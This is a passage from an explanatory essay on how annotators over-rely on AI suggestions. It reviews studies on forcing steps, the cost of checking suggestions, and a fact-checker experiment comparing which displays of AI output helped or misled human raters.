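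With about 30 people per group, this experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from the typed response. It also tested persuasion, and a slanted hotel recommendation isn't wrong in the way an emissions figure can be. But the plain warning worked, while the constant "Verify" label in Skitka's cockpit study had not, perhaps because the warning appeared only when the program detected something suspicious. Employers could also show warnings only on suspicious suggested labels if they had a detector that found errors better than chance.

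Forcing steps should help most when people can do the task but haven't tried, and least when they lack the knowledge or evidence to do it, which may explain the mixed results. A person who pauses over a bat-and-ball puzzle can work out the right answer, but someone who pauses over a patient's future behavior may have nothing firmer than the AI's estimate to go on.

### Making a check cheaper than the task

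Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat reliance as a choice in which people weigh effort against benefit. They ran five studies with 731 participants. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues' summary, explanations reduced overreliance only when using the explanation to check the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone.

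This would explain why so many explanations fail. Suppose the emissions tool explains a suggested figure by saying it "matches the company's reported direct emissions for 2020". The annotator still has to search the table to confirm it, so the explanation saves her no work and may reassure her enough to skip the search. If the tool instead highlights the cell it took the figure from, she can quickly see whether that cell is in the right row and column.

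A made-up example shows how quick a check has to be to justify an annotator's time. Suppose she values a correct label at 10 cents and her time at 20 cents a minute, and she always catches a wrong suggestion when she checks it. If 10% of suggestions are wrong, a check is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1 cent to her on average, or three seconds of her time. That is enough to look at a highlighted cell, but not to spend a minute searching the table. If the model improves until only 2% of its suggestions are wrong, a check is worth 0.2 cents, or just over half a second. So as models improve, tools have to make checking even easier for it to stay worthwhile.

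Her employer may value checking more than she does. If each wrong figure in the database costs the firm $50, a one-minute check that costs 20 cents is worth $1 to the firm even at a 2% error rate. It is rational for the annotator to skip the check, because she bears its cost and the firm gets nearly all of the benefit. Paying her by the hour would bring her incentives closer to the firm's, as would a bonus for accuracy, although bonuses have had mixed results.

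Effort is only part of the explanation, though. The charts of GPT-4o's values in the experiment by Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues may have made writers use less of its text, but they didn't make its completions any harder to accept. Effort also doesn't explain why people who check an answer sometimes misjudge what they find, as some of the engineering students did in the spacecraft simulation.

### Dividing the work with an AI fact-checker

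Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested several of these ideas together at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Raters from Prolific judged whether individual sentences written by Google's chatbot were factually accurate. Specially trained raters had already determined which of the 1,918 sentences were accurate.

The researchers had also built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, picks out quotations as evidence, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the majority verdict from the runs that met the required format. Its confidence was the share of those runs that agreed with the majority. If 30 of 40 usable runs called a sentence accurate, the verdict was "accurate" with 75% confidence.

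The AI fact-checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of unaided raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the raters' majority. Jain and colleagues therefore used the raters' majority verdict on those 280 sentences and kept the AI's verdict on the other 1,638, which raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%.

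This arrangement prevents overreliance on most items by not asking a person about them, but it also leaves the AI's confident mistakes in place. Based on the figures, the fact-checker was wrong on about 236 sentences, and only about 111 of these were among the 280 that people judged. The other 125 or so would go into the data unchecked. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences on which they measured the result, which probably makes it look slightly better than it should. The method is no use to an employer who wants to know what people think, because people answer only one question in seven.

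### Which kind of help misled the raters

The 280 difficult sentences are a hard test for an assistant, because the AI is less accurate on them than the people it is supposed to help. Jain and colleagues gave nine groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output and compared them with a group that worked without it. Each group had about 70 people. These are the average results for individual raters in three of the groups:

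| What raters saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All 280 sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% isn't a published figure but follows from the other two in its row and the AI's accuracy.)

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did best when the AI was right and worst when it was wrong. They were told in the tutorial that the AI made mistakes, and its verdicts were labeled on screen as possibly incorrect, but they still misjudged many sentences they would have judged correctly alone. Showing a verdict with a confidence score also led to overreliance, even without the reasoning. The scores on these sentences were all low, but people still followed the wrong verdicts.

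The raters who saw only search results and quotations had to draw their own conclusions. They did better than unaided raters when the AI's hidden verdict was right and no worse when it was wrong, which is close to ideal. The evidence for their overall gain of six points is moderate, with a p-value of 0.023 in a comparison that included nine kinds of assistance. They did not do significantly better than raters who saw the full output. The harm from showing wrong verdicts with reasoning is more certain (p < 0.001).

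When the AI was wrong, raters who saw the evidence and reasoning but no verdicts did somewhat worse than the unaided group. The difference could be chance, but it gives some reason to doubt that hiding the label, as in *ReasonScaffold*, removes the model's influence.

In another version, raters saw two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. This did not reliably help or hurt them. It put twice as much text on the screen as any other version, so the raters may have ignored it.

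The better display depends on how often the AI errs. Compared with evidence alone, the full output raised raters' accuracy by about 7 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 19 when the AI was wrong. If raters reacted the same way elsewhere, the full output would be better whenever fewer than about a quarter of the verdicts were wrong. On these 280 sentences, 39.5% of the verdicts were wrong. A company that tested both displays on all 1,918 sentences, where the AI errs 12% of the time, might choose the full output and then give it to raters who see only the hard cases, where evidence alone may work better.

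### When the raters improved

Jain and colleagues then ran the evidence display again to collect enough ratings for a majority vote. Using those votes for the 280 sentences raised accuracy on the whole set to 91.3%, two percentage points higher than with unaided raters. But earlier participants could join this round, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

A later round suggests that practice mattered a lot. Unaided raters' accuracy on the difficult sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%. Combining their majority votes with the AI's confident verdicts gave 90.3% accuracy on the whole set, and adding the evidence display gave 90.5%, so the display no longer made a measurable difference. Showing raters everything, including the AI's verdicts and confidence, now reduced their accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

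In the puzzle experiments by Shaw and Nave, too, people who did better alone had less to gain from a chatbot and more to lose. An employer who leaves a good design in place for a year may find that the annotators have become skilled enough for the tool to hold them back. The model will also have changed by then. The fact-checker was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 2024, and with a stronger model there would probably be fewer sentences on which an ordinary rater does better than the fact-checker.

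### Time, irritation and habit

Withholding suggestions slows annotators down. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a model's labels for the emotions in 40 short texts and later assigned labels without seeing the model's, which took about 50% longer. An answer-first protocol adds at least that much time, because people still have to read the suggestion afterwards. Less demanding checks may not save time either. Every form of assistance that Jain and colleagues tried slowed raters down, and the evidence display was among the slowest, perhaps because people followed the links and read the sources.

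These designs also lose some of the benefit of good suggestions, as the evidence display did when the AI was right. People who have committed to an answer may defend it against a correct suggestion. Before adopting a forcing step, a project should therefore measure how often workers override correct suggestions as well as how often they accept wrong ones.

The effects may also fade. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research in which people came to ignore repeated security warnings, though more slowly when the warnings' appearance varied. An annotator who must answer before seeing a suggestion could similarly start entering any label just to reveal it. The employer could detect this by comparing the accuracy of her first answers with that of people who never see suggestions. Most tests of cognitive forcing have been too short to show whether people start doing this.

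A project can limit the extra time by asking annotators for a first answer on only some of the items. Suppose 10,000 items take 100 hours to label with suggestions in view and 150 hours without. Having annotators answer a random tenth unaided before they see the suggestions adds about 15 hours. This gives the project 1,000 independent answers, enough to estimate to within about 2.5 percentage points how often the model matches an unaided person. The project can also measure how far its annotators follow the model by comparing those answers with the labels people gave when the suggestion was visible from the start.
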